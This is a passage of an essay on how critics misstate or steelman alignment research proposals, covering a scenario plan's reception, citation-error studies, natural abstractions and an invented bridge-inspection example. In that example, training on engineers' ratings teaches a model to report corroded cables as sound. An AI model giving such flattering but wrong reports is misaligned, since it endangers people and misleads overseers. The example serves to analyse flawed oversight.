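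He is right that the text needs dates, because several of its arguments depend on how long things take, such as how long a treaty lasts or how soon a hidden project could succeed. But Twyman doesn't fit his description of people who were never going to engage. Twyman had followed the group's work closely and knew that the happy ending required leaders to make wise choices, and he still subtracted one title from the other.

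The scenario could have kept its dates in the text and left 2040 out of its title. That year is a strange one to emphasise, because at least one contributor doesn't take it very seriously. Alexander, speaking only for himself, says that the scenario has superintelligence arrive soon after 2040 "just for narrative flow". If the trusted AI systems of that time say they need until 2100 to be sure it is safe, he thinks people should give them that long. A title without a year would probably have attracted fewer readers, though, because it wouldn't have echoed *AI 2027*.

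Ngo's further criticism is harder to fix. He called the plan an optimistic forecast, and said that readers can't easily tell which parts the authors are aiming for and which they included for realism. Mowshowitz reports that many people had this difficulty. For example, one critic could not imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in their country in 2030. This objection is serious if the plan depends on those data centres, but if they are there to fill out the story, the authors could put them somewhere else. Thomas Larsen, another author, replied to Ngo by pointing to a supplement that separates the aspirations from the predictions, but a reader who finds the main text too long is unlikely to open it.

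### Objections that were "not intended to pass ITTs"

Mowshowitz also listed ten common criticisms of Plan A, "translated into my language (not intended to pass ITTs)", meaning that he wasn't trying to pass the ideological Turing test. In his version of one objection, the critic admits to opposing anything that resembles a slowdown and to trying to make the idea look naive. No critic would describe their own view that way. Later in the post he quotes many critics directly, so readers can compare his versions with theirs.

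| Mowshowitz's version | A critic's own argument |
|---|---|
| China would never do it. | Yishan: China might accept equality with the United States in AI, but not a deal that makes American superiority permanent. |
| The market can handle alignment, so stop worrying. | Maxwell Tabarrok: alignment and control make products more useful, so companies will keep improving them. |
| Controls on computing power amount to dystopia. | Ramez Naam: the authors mean well, but their restrictions violate at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments. |
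| This still would not work. | Nate Soares: people and AI systems working on alignment together would probably settle on wrong answers. |

In his list, Mowshowitz answers the claim that China would never agree with "Not with that attitude." This is a reasonable reply to a slogan, but it doesn't address Yishan's reason. He later concedes that if Yishan's argument is correct, there is probably no deal that both countries would accept, although desperate times could change that. Anyone who read only the list would think the objection was much weaker than Mowshowitz believes it to be.

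Symmetrical objections don't show that the scenario is doing something right, though he also suggests they do. Critics who think the plan is too fast and critics who think it is too slow can't both be right. But it could easily be true that neither America nor China would ever agree, which would make the plan less likely to succeed.

John Wentworth wanted Paul Christiano to correct his uncharitable summaries, whereas Mowshowitz mostly uses his own versions of the critics' arguments as a list to reply to. Readers can tell from his label that they shouldn't take the list as a record of what the critics think, but the label doesn't make his replies answer the critics any better.

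Tabarrok, one of those critics, asked whether the best plan was still to "pause and let us figure out what to do", and what anyone could have learned by pausing in 2023 about making Mythos, a powerful 2026 model, safe. Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, replied, "That's not the plan we recommend," and asked whether Tabarrok had read it. Larsen said the authors want to scale quickly to AI systems as capable as top human experts, and pause only then. Tabarrok answered that the plan's number one recommendation is "Buy Time".

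Tabarrok and Larsen both simplified the plan. Tabarrok left out the years of rapid progress before the long pause. These matter to his question about 2023 because researchers then had no expert-level AI systems to help them, whereas under Plan A they would have many. But he didn't make up the emphasis on buying time, which ITmedia also reports as a principle of the plan. Larsen, in his correction, left out the halt to new models in 2029.

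Tabarrok's main objection still stands after the correction. He thinks governments should not restrict property rights and hand power to new institutions without a very clear picture of both the risks and the solutions. Plan A has no solution to alignment, only the hope that expert-level AI systems will help people find one in the 2030s. Soares doubts that they will, though he praised Plan A as the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen. His objection is more useful than Tabarrok's because it is about the step on which the plan depends.

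### A surveillance state or a licensing system

Several critics called the plan's rules for chips an Orwellian dystopia or a global panopticon. Alexander answered them in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* by listing the rules. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would have to register with the government and accept inspections. Customers would need permission to resell chips. Data centres would have to be secure against cyberattack, and those that train AI would also have to publish basic information about their work and be able to prove what code they were running. The chips would eventually contain software that lets either the United States or China stop them.

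He compared this with US regulation of addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies have to register and allow inspections, which is a nuisance for doctors and patients but hasn't put the whole country under surveillance. He also pointed out that nobody would need a licence for a laptop, because the rules are for specialised chips that cost tens of thousands of dollars each.

Alexander conceded that the plan has real costs. After 2030, it would ban training new open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download. To make up for this, the plan would force companies to publish their algorithms, but Alexander worries that a less idealistic government could pass the ban without the publication rule. This objection is much better than the one about laptops, and it applies to the plan as written.

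Alexander's comparison with Xanax is also a kind of rounding, because it likens the plan to familiar paperwork, much as the critics had likened it to a familiar dystopia. He was careful to say that his list covered only the chip regulations, but a reader could mistake it for everything in the plan that involves monitoring. His earlier post had described special economic zones to which the countries would restrict AI-assisted growth, with heavy monitoring by all parties. A critic worried about surveillance could reasonably bring those up.

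Reading the proposals doesn't always soften a critic. Mowshowitz praised Naam for going through the scenario and listing its restrictions, but Naam still called them "a recipe for authoritarianism". He also said he would change his mind if he saw evidence of a fast takeoff, a risk of losing control, and AI systems that might plausibly act against people.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thought most of the dispute came down to whether AI will remain a normal technology or superintelligence will arrive in 2030 by default. He would side with the critics if AI remains a normal technology. Otherwise he would be closer to supporting Plan A, which he considers naive but less naive than the alternatives. He doesn't know which to expect. Mowshowitz agreed that anyone who doesn't expect superintelligence soon should oppose Plan A and say so plainly. That objection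 requires hardly any knowledge of the plan's details, so relying on a poor summary of the plan does little to weaken it.

### Quotation errors in medical papers

The reception of one scenario can't show how often summaries go wrong. Researchers have measured this more systematically in medicine, by checking whether papers support the claims that authors cite them for. In these studies, a quotation error is a reference that doesn't support the claim, whether or not the author copied any words.

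Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, combined 28 studies of quotation accuracy and estimated that 25.4 per cent of quotations contained an error and 11.9 per cent contained a major one. The lowest estimate in any of the studies was 6.7 per cent. Indirect references, which cite a paper that only repeats the claim from another source, accounted for less than a sixth of the problems.

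Their update, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (2025), covers 46 studies and about 32,000 quotations. The total error rate was 16.9 per cent, and the rate of major errors was 8.0 per cent. Baethge and Jergas found no significant trend over time, so the drop from the earlier review probably has more to do with which studies they included than with authors becoming more careful.

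These errors add up when people rely on each other's summaries. Suppose three writers pass on a claim, each working from the previous one's account, and each has a 16.9 per cent chance of getting it wrong. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one writer gets it wrong is 1 − 0.831³, or about 43 per cent. For major errors alone, it is about 22 per cent. Real chains may be more accurate, because some writers go back to the original, or less accurate, because all the writers may be drawn to the same simplification.

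In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), Steven Greenberg traced how the literature cited the claim that the muscles of people with the disease inclusion body myositis produce beta amyloid, a protein best known from Alzheimer's disease, and are injured by it. He found 242 papers that addressed the claim, linked by 675 citations. Those citations formed 220,553 paths from paper to paper that supported the claim.

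Greenberg found that authors tended not to cite papers that weakened or refuted the claim. Many papers repeated the claim but contained no data on the question, so they made it look better supported without adding any evidence. Some authors also cited hypotheses as facts. For example, one paper might suggest that the protein could injure muscle, and a later paper might cite the first as having shown that it does. Greenberg found the same habits in successful applications for government research grants.

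The same thing could happen to a misreading of an alignment research proposal. If three critics repeat one person's claim that a plan assumes away the hard part, a newcomer will see four people who appear to agree, though only one of them may have read the plan.

### Language models that drop the limits

People now often get their summaries from language models. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), Peters and Chin-Yee checked whether 4,900 summaries by 10 models drew broader conclusions than the scientific texts they summarized. In a typical case, the summary changes the tense, so that a treatment that "was effective" for the patients in a study becomes one that "is effective".

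Most of the models overgeneralised, even when Peters and Chin-Yee asked them to be accurate. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised at rates between 26 and 73 per cent. The newer models in the test tended to do worse than the older ones.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with summaries by people, and found that the odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high for the models. The difference in probability is smaller than that ratio suggests. If people overgeneralised in 10 per cent of their summaries, for example, the models would do so in about 35 per cent, which is 3.5 times as often.

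All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about the systems people use in late 2026. This type of error is still worth watching for because it distorts conditional proposals more than any other. "The monitor flagged 900 of 1,000 planted changes" and "the monitor flags changes that disable a log" differ in the same way as the two sentences about the treatment.

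### Why these rates don't transfer to alignment research

The medical studies' error rate of about one in six can't be assumed to hold for summaries of alignment research. Those studies cover all kinds of citations, most of them friendly or routine, and a critic looking for faults may be more or less careful than the writers of those citations. Medical papers also usually report a result that readers can check a summary against. An alignment research proposal may consist mostly of arguments, and its authors may disagree about what it claims, as happened with Guaranteed Safe AI.

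Published disputes don't show how often summaries are inaccurate either. People write replies when they feel misrepresented and mostly stay silent when a critic gets them right, so accurate summaries are badly underrepresented.

To measure how often critics misstate proposals, researchers could draw a random sample of critical posts and papers, find every sentence that restates a proposal, and have two people compare each one with the original. They would also need to ask the proposal's authors, but not let them decide, since they may be tempted to reject an accurate summary that makes their plan look bad. Researchers should also record whether each objection still applies to the original proposal, because a high error rate would matter much less if most of the objections did.

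## Whether a critic should evaluate a strengthened version

A careless summary usually makes a proposal easier to attack. Some critics do the opposite and steelman it, repairing the argument's weak points before they respond. Many people consider this fair and generous, but others consider it another form of misrepresentation. Skeptic Ink's *Against Steelmanning* (2018) calls steelmanning impractical and unethical in argument, debate or criticism. People who discuss alignment research on LessWrong have argued about it for years.

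### Bensinger's objections to steelmanning and charity

Rob Bensinger, the colleague who commented on a draft of Soares's review, collected the objections in *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche* (2022). He considers steelmanning an occasionally useful skill but doesn't want people to use it in most arguments. He would rather they stayed civil, tried to learn about the subject, looked for cruxes and aimed to pass each other's ideological Turing test (ITT). In his version of the test, a critic has to describe someone's beliefs and reasoning correctly but, unlike the impostor in Caplan's chat room, doesn't have to imitate their jargon.

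His main argument is that what a person believes is a question of fact. If researchers believe something false, a critic who replaces it with a similar but more sensible belief gets that fact wrong, however kind the motive. The replacement makes the researchers' mistake harder to notice and learn from. It also makes their later decisions harder to understand, because those decisions follow from what they actually believe.

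Bensinger objects even more strongly to "charity", because people use the word for both being friendly and having accurate beliefs about others. These goals can conflict when a critic has to report that a team believes something implausible. He adds that anyone can escape an unwelcome argument online by calling it uncharitable and leaving. He once conceded that the vagueness might be useful, because it lets people drop a false view without embarrassment by claiming they had meant the sensible one. He later decided that people should abandon the word and instead guard against their bias towards thinking badly of opponents.

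One reader had never seen the word "charity" cause harm and asked for examples. Another remembered a debating website whose moderators took the principle of charity to mean that people are basically good, and so banned cynical arguments about corruption. This is weak evidence, since the reader couldn't remember the website's name. The objection also mostly doesn't apply to Quine's principle, because a linguist who rejects a silly translation is trying to find out what the speaker believes.

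A third reader noted that charity in academic work mostly means strengthening an argument, and doesn't extend to assuming that a study collected its data without bias, because the paper has to show that. Similarly, if a team doesn't report how often its monitor raises false alarms, a critic doesn't have to assume that the rate is low.

### What Yudkowsky and Karnofsky said

Bensinger quotes earlier statements by Eliezer Yudkowsky and by Holden Karnofsky, who led the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In 2016 Yudkowsky commented on Ozy Brennan's essay criticising steelmanning. He wrote that steelmanning is for people who have met only a garbled version of an idea, such as the self-help author Deepak Chopra's version of quantum mechanics, and don't want to dismiss the real idea by mistake. He thought that steelmanning someone in a respectful conversation treats them as if they were as confused as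 Chopra.

Yudkowsky allowed some exceptions. A critic may offer a steelman to reveal the critic's own assumptions. A critic who accepts a conclusion for a different reason may also say so and ask whether that is enough to move on, but must be ready to hear that the original reason matters to a later step.

Karnofsky wrote in 2017, in a list of habits he follows in his public writing, that he tries to avoid "straw-manning, steel-manning, and nitpicking", and that steelmanned versions of his arguments rarely resemble his actual views. In a private Facebook thread, Yudkowsky said that he and Karnofsky were both on record as saying that steelmanning people is bad "and you should stop doing ...". The Karnofsky passage that Bensinger quotes is milder and describes only a personal habit and a frustration, though Karnofsky may have been blunter elsewhere.

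A later account of Yudkowsky's statement also left out his reasons. The main reply to Bensinger, *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* (2024), is by a writer whom commenters call Zack. Reviewing his own post later, Zack complained that the only reason given for the 2017 advice was that these two men were on record as saying it. But Yudkowsky had also said that a steelman usually turns out weaker than the real argument, and that if someone has no good argument, it is false to pretend they do. Readers who relied on Zack's account would think Yudkowsky had appealed only to authority.

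### The case for repairing arguments

Zack thinks Bensinger has the two practices backwards. He is usually much more interested in learning about the world than in other people's beliefs about it. He admits he couldn't pass an ITT for Islam or extrasensory perception. He considers this a real gap in his understanding, but he already has strong reasons to doubt both and doesn't have time to fill it.

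Zack also doesn't want people to have to pass his ITT before criticising him, because that would make it harder for them to tell him about flaws in his ideas. This is a good argument against requiring critics of research to pass the test first.

By contrast, he thinks repairing arguments comes naturally to anyone who wants to learn. If an objection to his idea contains a mistake but a corrected version would expose a serious weakness, he learns nothing by refuting the mistake. He compares this to programming, where he often accepts a colleague's suggestion with changes of his own, a practice so common that it has no special name. He also quotes Steven Kaas, who wrote in 2008 that people interested in producing truth will fix their opponents' arguments for them.

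The comparison fits published criticism less well. Programmers usually keep a record of who changed which line, and they can run the program to see whether the change works. The reader of a critical essay has no such record and may be relying on the essay for its account of the original proposal.

*In favor of steelmanning* (2023) gives the example of someone who feels sad and doesn't much like dogs, but whose friend recommends getting one. The friend's talk of how joyful dogs are is unconvincing, but the friend also mentions that a dog lying nearby makes the house feel less empty. The listener concentrates on that remark and realises that a cat would help. The post says that the "strongest" version of an argument is the one the person doing the steelmanning finds strongest, and that this person should treat the result like fan fiction. *Steelman as the inverse of the Intellectual Turing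 Test* similarly describes steelmanning as taking inspiration from an idea without aiming to understand it accurately. Getting a cat may be an excellent idea, but that doesn't show that the friend was right about dogs.

One reader of Bensinger's post made a stronger case, about academic papers. When one philosophy paper criticises another, this reader cares more about which conclusions are correct than about what the other author really thinks. If the original argument is bad but a good one lies close to it, the critic needs to notice the good one. Otherwise both writers can get stuck on particular arguments and counterarguments and lose sight of the question.

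The same reader imagined a family planning a holiday. Bob keeps suggesting ways to fit in a trip to Fun Park, and Alice keeps rejecting them. If Alice tried to work out the best possible trip herself, she might find one the family could take, or be able to show Bob why his other ideas wouldn't work either. Bensinger agreed that anyone asking whether a claim is true should consider the strong arguments on both sides, but he worried that people also use "steelmanning" to mean replacing the claim itself.

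Another reader asked how anyone could strengthen a view they hadn't understood. Zack accepted that people who would do very badly on an ITT should say "I don't get it" and leave the argument alone. But he thought understanding usually comes in degrees, so a person can follow a comment well enough to improve it without absorbing the worldview behind it.

A third reader explained how strengthening an argument can fail. Suppose an author has five reasons for a conclusion. One seems too obvious to mention and two are too complicated for a post that is already long, so the author publishes the other two, slightly garbled. The critic misunderstands these a little more, then strengthens what is left. The result may be weaker than the argument the author would have given if asked, although the critic believes it is stronger. Alignment research proposals are especially vulnerable to this because they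 depend so much on assumptions that their authors may not have written down.

Zack concedes that people who believe they are steelmanning sometimes construct worse arguments, and he recommends the ITT as the remedy. He still sees needing it as a sign that the conversation has gone wrong. In his review, Soares misdescribed the work of several researchers he respected, which suggests that needing the test is more ordinary than Zack thinks.

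One commenter thought steelmanning was suited to evaluating positions and the ITT to understanding people. Looking for the best arguments for and against a claim is a basic part of finding out whether it is true, while understanding a particular person matters most when you want to persuade or negotiate with them. Although the commenter admitted to rereading Zack's post too quickly to pass his ITT, the distinction is useful and supports Zack's view that critics don't need to pass the test first.

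### Training a model on engineers' ratings

In an invented plan that a critic might be tempted to improve, a team trains an AI model to write reports on suspension bridges from photographs and sensor readings, so that cities can close bridges for inspection less often. Engineers rate each report out of 10, and training makes the model more likely to write the kinds of report they rate highly. The plan depends on engineers being able to tell whether a report is right by comparing it with the photographs and readings.

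A critic thinks this premise is false, because a cable can corrode on the inside while everything the engineers can check looks normal. Suppose 5 per cent of the cables that look normal are corroded. The model can report that such a cable is sound or recommend opening it. Engineers rate the first answer 8, whether or not the cable is sound, and the second 6, because they would have to close the bridge. Training therefore favours reporting that the cable is sound, although this is wrong one time in 20.

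The critic thinks of a better premise, in which engineers could open one cable in ten at random and correct the rating if the report is wrong. The chance of catching an error in a reassuring report is then 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. If the engineers lower the rating to 0 when they catch an error, reassuring reports average 0.995 × 8 = 7.96. This is still higher than the 6 for recommending an internal inspection, so the repair achieves almost nothing. If they lower it to −500 instead, the average falls to 7.96 − 2.5 = 5.46, and training favours recommending an internal inspection.

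The critic now has a plan that might work, but presenting it as the team's would cause problems. The critic might, for example, refute a version nobody holds by objecting that opening one cable in ten would close too many bridges. This may be true, but it doesn't apply to the original plan, which has no random openings.

The critic might instead praise the team for checking its ratings against a random sample of cables, an idea the team rejects because it wants fewer closures. *Dangers of steelmanning / principle of charity* illustrates this error with an ancient Roman who travels to the present and reads an article that argues for higher unemployment benefits on grounds of equality. That argument makes no sense to him. Trying to be charitable, he decides that the benefits would demonstrate the nation's power and please Annona, the goddess Romans associated with their own dole, and he wonders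 why the author didn't say so. He now thinks better of the policy but still doesn't understand the author.

The Roman may also think his new argument has support because many intelligent people favour higher benefits, though none of them are thinking of Annona. A city could make the same mistake by trusting the random bridge openings because respected engineers seem to recommend them, when a critic made them up in an afternoon.

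The most dangerous error is to hide a flaw in the real plan. A critic who has mentally fixed the ratings may conclude that the plan is promising. A city that then follows the team's paper will train its model on the original ratings, and the model will learn to give reassuring reports about corroded cables, which would endanger people crossing the bridge. This is an example of Bensinger's warning that steelmanning makes mistakes harder to notice.

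### Judging the plan as stated, then the strengthened version

In a comment under *Dangers of steelmanning / principle of charity*, a reader proposed a way to distinguish charitable reading from steelmanning. A charitable reading overlooks slips and ambiguities, and it succeeds if the speaker would agree that this is what they meant. A steelman adds something the speaker didn't say, so anyone who offers one should present it as their own. Yudkowsky's exceptions allow for this, and *in favor of steelmanning* also tells people to be clear that a steelman is their own spin.

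A critic could therefore judge the plan as written, then judge a strengthened version, presented as the critic's own. In the bridge example, the critic would first write that the ratings reward reassuring reports because engineers can't see inside the cables. The critic would then suggest opening cables at random, with a heavy penalty, and add that the team may dislike this because it wants fewer closures. Readers would learn about the flaw without crediting the team with the repair, and objections to the extra closures would be directed at the critic's idea, not the team's plan.

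This method is harder to apply when the authors leave a premise unstated. If the paper never explains how engineers check a report, a critic who assumes the engineers open some cables might be interpreting the plan correctly or improving it. The critic could settle this by asking the team. If the team doesn't answer, the critic can judge both readings and tell readers that the paper is consistent with both.

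A steelman can sound condescending even when it is labelled as one, as if the authors weren't smart enough to make the stronger argument themselves. On the EA Forum copy of *in favor of steelmanning*, one commenter liked the comparison of steelmanning to fan fiction because it avoids implying that the critic can state the author's views better than the author can.

Another commenter there, who teaches undergraduates, had never consciously chosen between steelmanning and the ITT during a conversation, and compared doing so to balancing on a skateboard by stopping now and then to decide whether to lean left or right. This is a fair point about live conversation, but a critic writing an essay can revise it and put the two judgments in separate paragraphs.

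Critics can also misuse repairs to make a proposal look hopeless. A commenter on *in favor of steelmanning* described a debating technique in which a speaker points out a false assumption in an argument, shows how to do without it, and then says the argument still fails for another reason. The commenter warned that this isn't a nice way to act and that the repair must be real. A critic of the bridge plan could pretend to repair it by testing only the change that cuts a bad rating to 0, and then announcing that random openings don't help.

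Much of the disagreement between Bensinger and Zack arises because critics can be asking different questions. The table shows how a critic would answer each one for the bridges.

| Question | Method | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is this plan sound? | Judge it as its authors state it. | No, because it rewards reassuring reports about cables that engineers can't see into. |
| Is any plan of this kind sound? | Judge strengthened versions, labelled as the critic's own. | Perhaps, if cities will accept random openings and the penalty is large enough. |
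| Why do its authors believe in it? | Try to pass their ITT. | They may have worked only on bridges where the damage was visible. |

Steelmanning answers the second question better when the repair succeeds, because one working plan is enough to show that some plan of this kind can work. A failed repair shows very little, because somebody else may think of a better one. To argue that no such plan can work, a critic has to find a weakness that all of them share. For example, if nobody ever finds out what is inside the cables, engineers will give the same rating to a reassuring report on a sound cable and to one on a corroded cable that looks identical. The model then can't learn from those ratings to tell the two apart. This argument applies to every plan whose ratings depend only on appearances, so the critic doesn't have to strengthen any of them.

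Learning why authors believe in a plan can change a critic's verdict, even though their reasons don't make the plan sound. If the team had worked only on bridges with visible damage, its premise was true in its own experience, and the plan may be good for those bridges. A critic who went straight to improving the plan might never discover this, and might recommend opening cables on bridges that didn't need it.

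## Natural abstractions: a critique that restated the agenda first

John Wentworth had spread his natural abstractions agenda over many blog posts, which often build on each other and mostly give informal proofs, so critics who wanted to judge it as he stated it first had to piece it together. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) spent most of their very long critique, *Natural Abstractions*, explaining the agenda, and gave their own opinions at the end. The year before, Wentworth had corrected Nate Soares's short paraphrase of his work. He disputed several of the criticisms in *Natural Abstractions* but didn't complain about its description of his views.

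### The information that matters at a distance

A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but a few numbers, such as volume, density and temperature, are enough to predict how hard it will push on the walls of its container. Temperature summarises the molecules' separate motions, so nobody has to track each one. Collisions magnify tiny uncertainties so fast that the exact motion of each molecule soon becomes useless for prediction. In a sealed, insulated box, the total energy and the number of molecules stay the same, so they remain useful.

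In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth (2021) proposed that, for most of the physical world, the information about a system that matters "far away" from it, in space or in some other sense, is much lower-dimensional than the system itself, meaning that it takes far fewer numbers to write down. He thinks most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and that many different minds will arrive at approximately the same ones. In a short summary in *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he adds that something like this must be true fairly often for science to work as it does.

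The same reasoning applies to animals. A mouse running from a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving, but the movement of each hair on the cat has no effect that the mouse could predict. An animal with quite different goals would also need to know where the cat is.

If the hypothesis is true, AI systems will have concepts that people can recognise, which would make it easier to understand their internal workings and to give them goals. This would also ease the Alignment Research Center's worry that translating an AI's knowledge into human terms could become too complicated. If the hypothesis is false, researchers may have to work harder to make AI systems use human concepts.

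### Nine claims instead of one

Wentworth had divided his hypothesis into three parts. Chan and colleagues divided it into nine claims, eight of which form two groups that they thought people sometimes confuse. The universality hypothesis (claims 1a to 1d) is that many minds learn similar abstractions. The redundant information hypothesis (claims 2a to 2d) is that a particular kind of mathematics describes those abstractions. Claim 0 is background to both.

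| Claim | Example or qualification |
|---|---|
| 0. The universe allows good summaries. | An engineer can treat a chip as a logical circuit and ignore the electrons. |
| 1a. Most minds learn subsets of the same abstractions. | One mind may track a gear's speed and another its temperature, but neither tracks the jiggling of one atom. |
| 1b. These abstractions are roughly discrete. | Minds track speed or temperature, and don't track arbitrary mixtures of the two. |
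| 1c. General-purpose minds can learn all of them. | Someone who has never seen snow can learn the concept from a few examples. |
| 1d. Humans and machine learning models both use them. | Humans need not use every natural abstraction. |
| 2a. Natural abstractions depend only on redundant information. | Any small patch of a gear is enough to estimate how fast the whole gear turns. |
| 2b. Resampling or minimal latents can define redundancy. | Wentworth was less confident of this than of most of the other claims. |
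| 2c. Most information is not redundant. | Nobody can work out one atom's velocity from a distant part of the gear. |
| 2d. Locality, noise and chaos explain why. | Details have to pass through many steps and get lost on the way. |

In claim 2b, resampling means erasing one variable at a time and drawing a new value for it based on all the others. After many rounds, any remaining information about the original values must have been stored in more than one place. A minimal latent is the smallest variable that, once its value is known, makes the parts of a system independent of each other.

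The division helps because evidence for one claim may have no bearing on another. For example, when an image-generating network develops an internal concept of a tree, this supports claim 1d but not any particular definition of redundancy.

Chan and colleagues carefully distinguished Wentworth's views from their own. They warned readers that they were not Wentworth and might have misunderstood him, and they put their disagreements in a separate final part. They used "natural abstraction" for the general idea and "redundant information abstraction" for the mathematical object, so that readers would not mistake a result about one for a result about the other. When they had only sketched a proof, they said so, and for one result they wrote that they couldn't be sure a proof was possible.

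They also met Wentworth in person and showed him a draft. He told them that one of his planned proofs had failed and that he now thought the whole statement was 80 per cent likely to be wrong. He also said the proof sketch of another theorem was incorrect. A critic who had worked only from the posts might have spent pages attacking results that Wentworth no longer trusted.

After the conversations, the critics still weren't sure they fully understood one of Wentworth's explanations, so they printed it in a footnote. He said that a natural abstraction might be a hidden variable that people can only estimate from the physical state of the world, just as the average energy of the particles in one part of a gas is an estimate of the gas's temperature.

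### The telephone theorem in two versions

In *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), Wentworth models how information travels through the world as a game of telephone, in which players whisper a message from one person to the next and it usually comes out garbled. Heat from a toaster, for example, reaches a distant thermometer through many layers of air, and each layer corresponds to a player. He writes the messages as a Markov chain, M₀ → M₁ → M₂ → …, in which each message depends on earlier ones only through the one just before it.

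Wentworth concluded that in the long run a chain completely loses any information that it doesn't conserve almost perfectly. Whatever survives travels in what he calls deterministic constraints, which are functions fₙ of the messages that satisfy, in the limit of large n,

fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁)

If players garble the words but always keep the same number of them, the number of words is a quantity of this kind.

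Chan wrote the formal proof for the 2023 critique. In that version, the chain X₀ → X₁ → X₂ → … can be any Markov chain whose variables are either discrete or absolutely continuous (they have a probability density). For any such chain there are functions fₜ with two properties:

- P(X₀ | Xₜ) = P(X₀ | fₜ(Xₜ)), so fₜ(Xₜ) keeps everything in message t that helps to predict the original message.
- fₜ(Xₜ) converges in probability as t increases, so it eventually almost stops changing.

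The critics also specified fₜ, which can be chosen as fₜ(Xₜ) = P(X₀ | Xₜ), the probabilities that player t should give to each possible original message. The proof relies on mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. The mutual information between X₀ and Xₜ can't rise along the chain or fall below zero, so it must settle at some level. Once it has nearly settled, successive players have nearly the same probabilities.

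Suppose that the message is "yes" or "no", with equal probability, and each player passes on the opposite of what they heard one time in ten. The chance that the word is still right after t passes is ½ + ½ × 0.8ᵗ. This is 90 per cent after one pass, about 55 per cent after ten and 50.6 per cent after twenty. The chance approaches 50 per cent as the passes continue, so later players can learn almost nothing about the original message from the word they hear.

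Now suppose each player instead passes on a perfect photocopy of a 300-page book. The theorem still applies, but fₜ(Xₜ) now identifies the entire book. The theorem therefore puts no limit on the size of the summary, which the notation fₙ had made easy to miss. Wentworth had sometimes cited the theorem as showing that distant parts of a system interact only through a "relatively low-dimensional summary". He had also called this claim "basically proven", though he noted in the same passage that he hadn't yet dealt with the dimension. The critics replied that low dimension was the point of the claim. Temperature is useful because one number replaces enormously many molecular motions, and the theorem doesn't explain why this is possible.

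The restatement also corrected the word "deterministic", because the constraint may never hold exactly at any finite stage. Wentworth had explained this himself with pieces of string. Someone cuts two copies of a string, then two copies of each copy, and so on, with an independent random error of standard deviation σ in each cut. After n rounds, the average length of the 2ⁿ pieces differs from the original with a standard deviation of

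σ√(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)

This never exceeds σ. If σ is one centimetre, the 1,024 pieces left after ten rounds still reveal the original length to within about a centimetre. But the average almost never stays exactly the same from one round to the next.

In a later project update, Wentworth summarised his own theorem without this qualification and wrote of "quantities which are exactly equal". Chan and colleagues acknowledged that he knew about the exception and had given it a whole section in the original post, but they worried about readers who learned the theorem only from a summary.

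A reader had already identified the problem with size in a short comment titled "Uncharitable Summary" on Wentworth's post. According to the reader, the theorem shows only that keeping the probabilities of the original message is enough, and that these probabilities eventually stop changing. The reader called the first part tautological but found the proof interesting. Despite its label, this summary is more accurate than the claim about low dimensions. Lang's *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* had also given a rigorous version of the theorem for variables with finitely many values. The critique's version was more general, and its proof covered information that settles gradually, while Wentworth's appendix had proved only the case where two messages carry exactly the same information about the original.

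### What Wentworth accepted and what he disputed

Wentworth agreed with several of the main criticisms. The critics had pointed out that his results measure how much information two minds share but not how each mind represents it. Their example was a function that scrambles a number and is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The number and its scrambled version contain the same information, but someone who has only the scrambled version can't use it. Similarly, two minds could share an abstraction under the mathematical definition and still be unable to understand each other. Wentworth replied that he totally agreed and had mainly been working on this problem for the past month.

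Wentworth also agreed that his theorems concern infinite limits while useful concepts apply at finite distances. A gear's speed, for example, matters to someone a few feet away, but noise will have erased any sign of it in another galaxy. He said he had been "a bit overexcited" about low dimensions and had made too strong a claim. He had relied on intuitions from physics to get from deterministic constraints to low-dimensional ones, and now thought this step arguably didn't hold in general.

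Wentworth disputed the objection that his definitions depend on how someone divides a system into variables. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a point. Knowing one particle's position then gives you information about the other's, so the system contains redundant information. But a physicist could instead describe the pair by their centre of mass and the distance between them, and according to the critics, the redundancy then disappears. Wentworth answered that physical influences are local, which gives a strongly preferred way to divide the world into neighbouring patches.

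One of the critics restated this answer in their own words before responding, and remained tentatively sceptical. Physicists often describe many particles by their centre of mass, which isn't confined to any one patch. If equally reasonable descriptions of the same system give different abstractions, the definition doesn't explain why different minds would agree on one set. This could be a crux for the redundant information hypothesis, and neither side settled it.

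The critics and Wentworth also disagreed about method. The critics were worried that Wentworth had published no major experiments almost two years after announcing a project to test the hypothesis. Wentworth said he had run fairly simple checks on networks that process handwritten digits. He was trying to find the right answers quickly, and thought researchers shouldn't formalise an idea until they know which formal version is right. The critics' account of the telephone theorem was a good reply to his point about formalising, since writing the theorem out precisely had shown which of his conclusions it didn't support.

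Wentworth said in his defence that his proof sketches were only as precise as he expected the eventual theory to allow, a point the long restatement had missed. The critic who answered him hadn't realised this, and had understood from the posts that Wentworth considered a large part of the theory finished. So the critics had described his claims accurately but may have misjudged how finished he thought the work was. Wentworth later told the critic, "Perhaps your instincts here are better than mine!" and admitted that the finite case had turned out to be harder than he expected.

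### What a critic could learn from one sentence

*Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) begins with someone else's one-sentence summary of the hypothesis: some low-dimensional summaries of the world capture the information relevant for prediction, and a wide variety of cognitive systems should converge on them. This describes Wentworth's view fairly. A critic who had read only that sentence could still ask whether minds converge and what experiments would show it.

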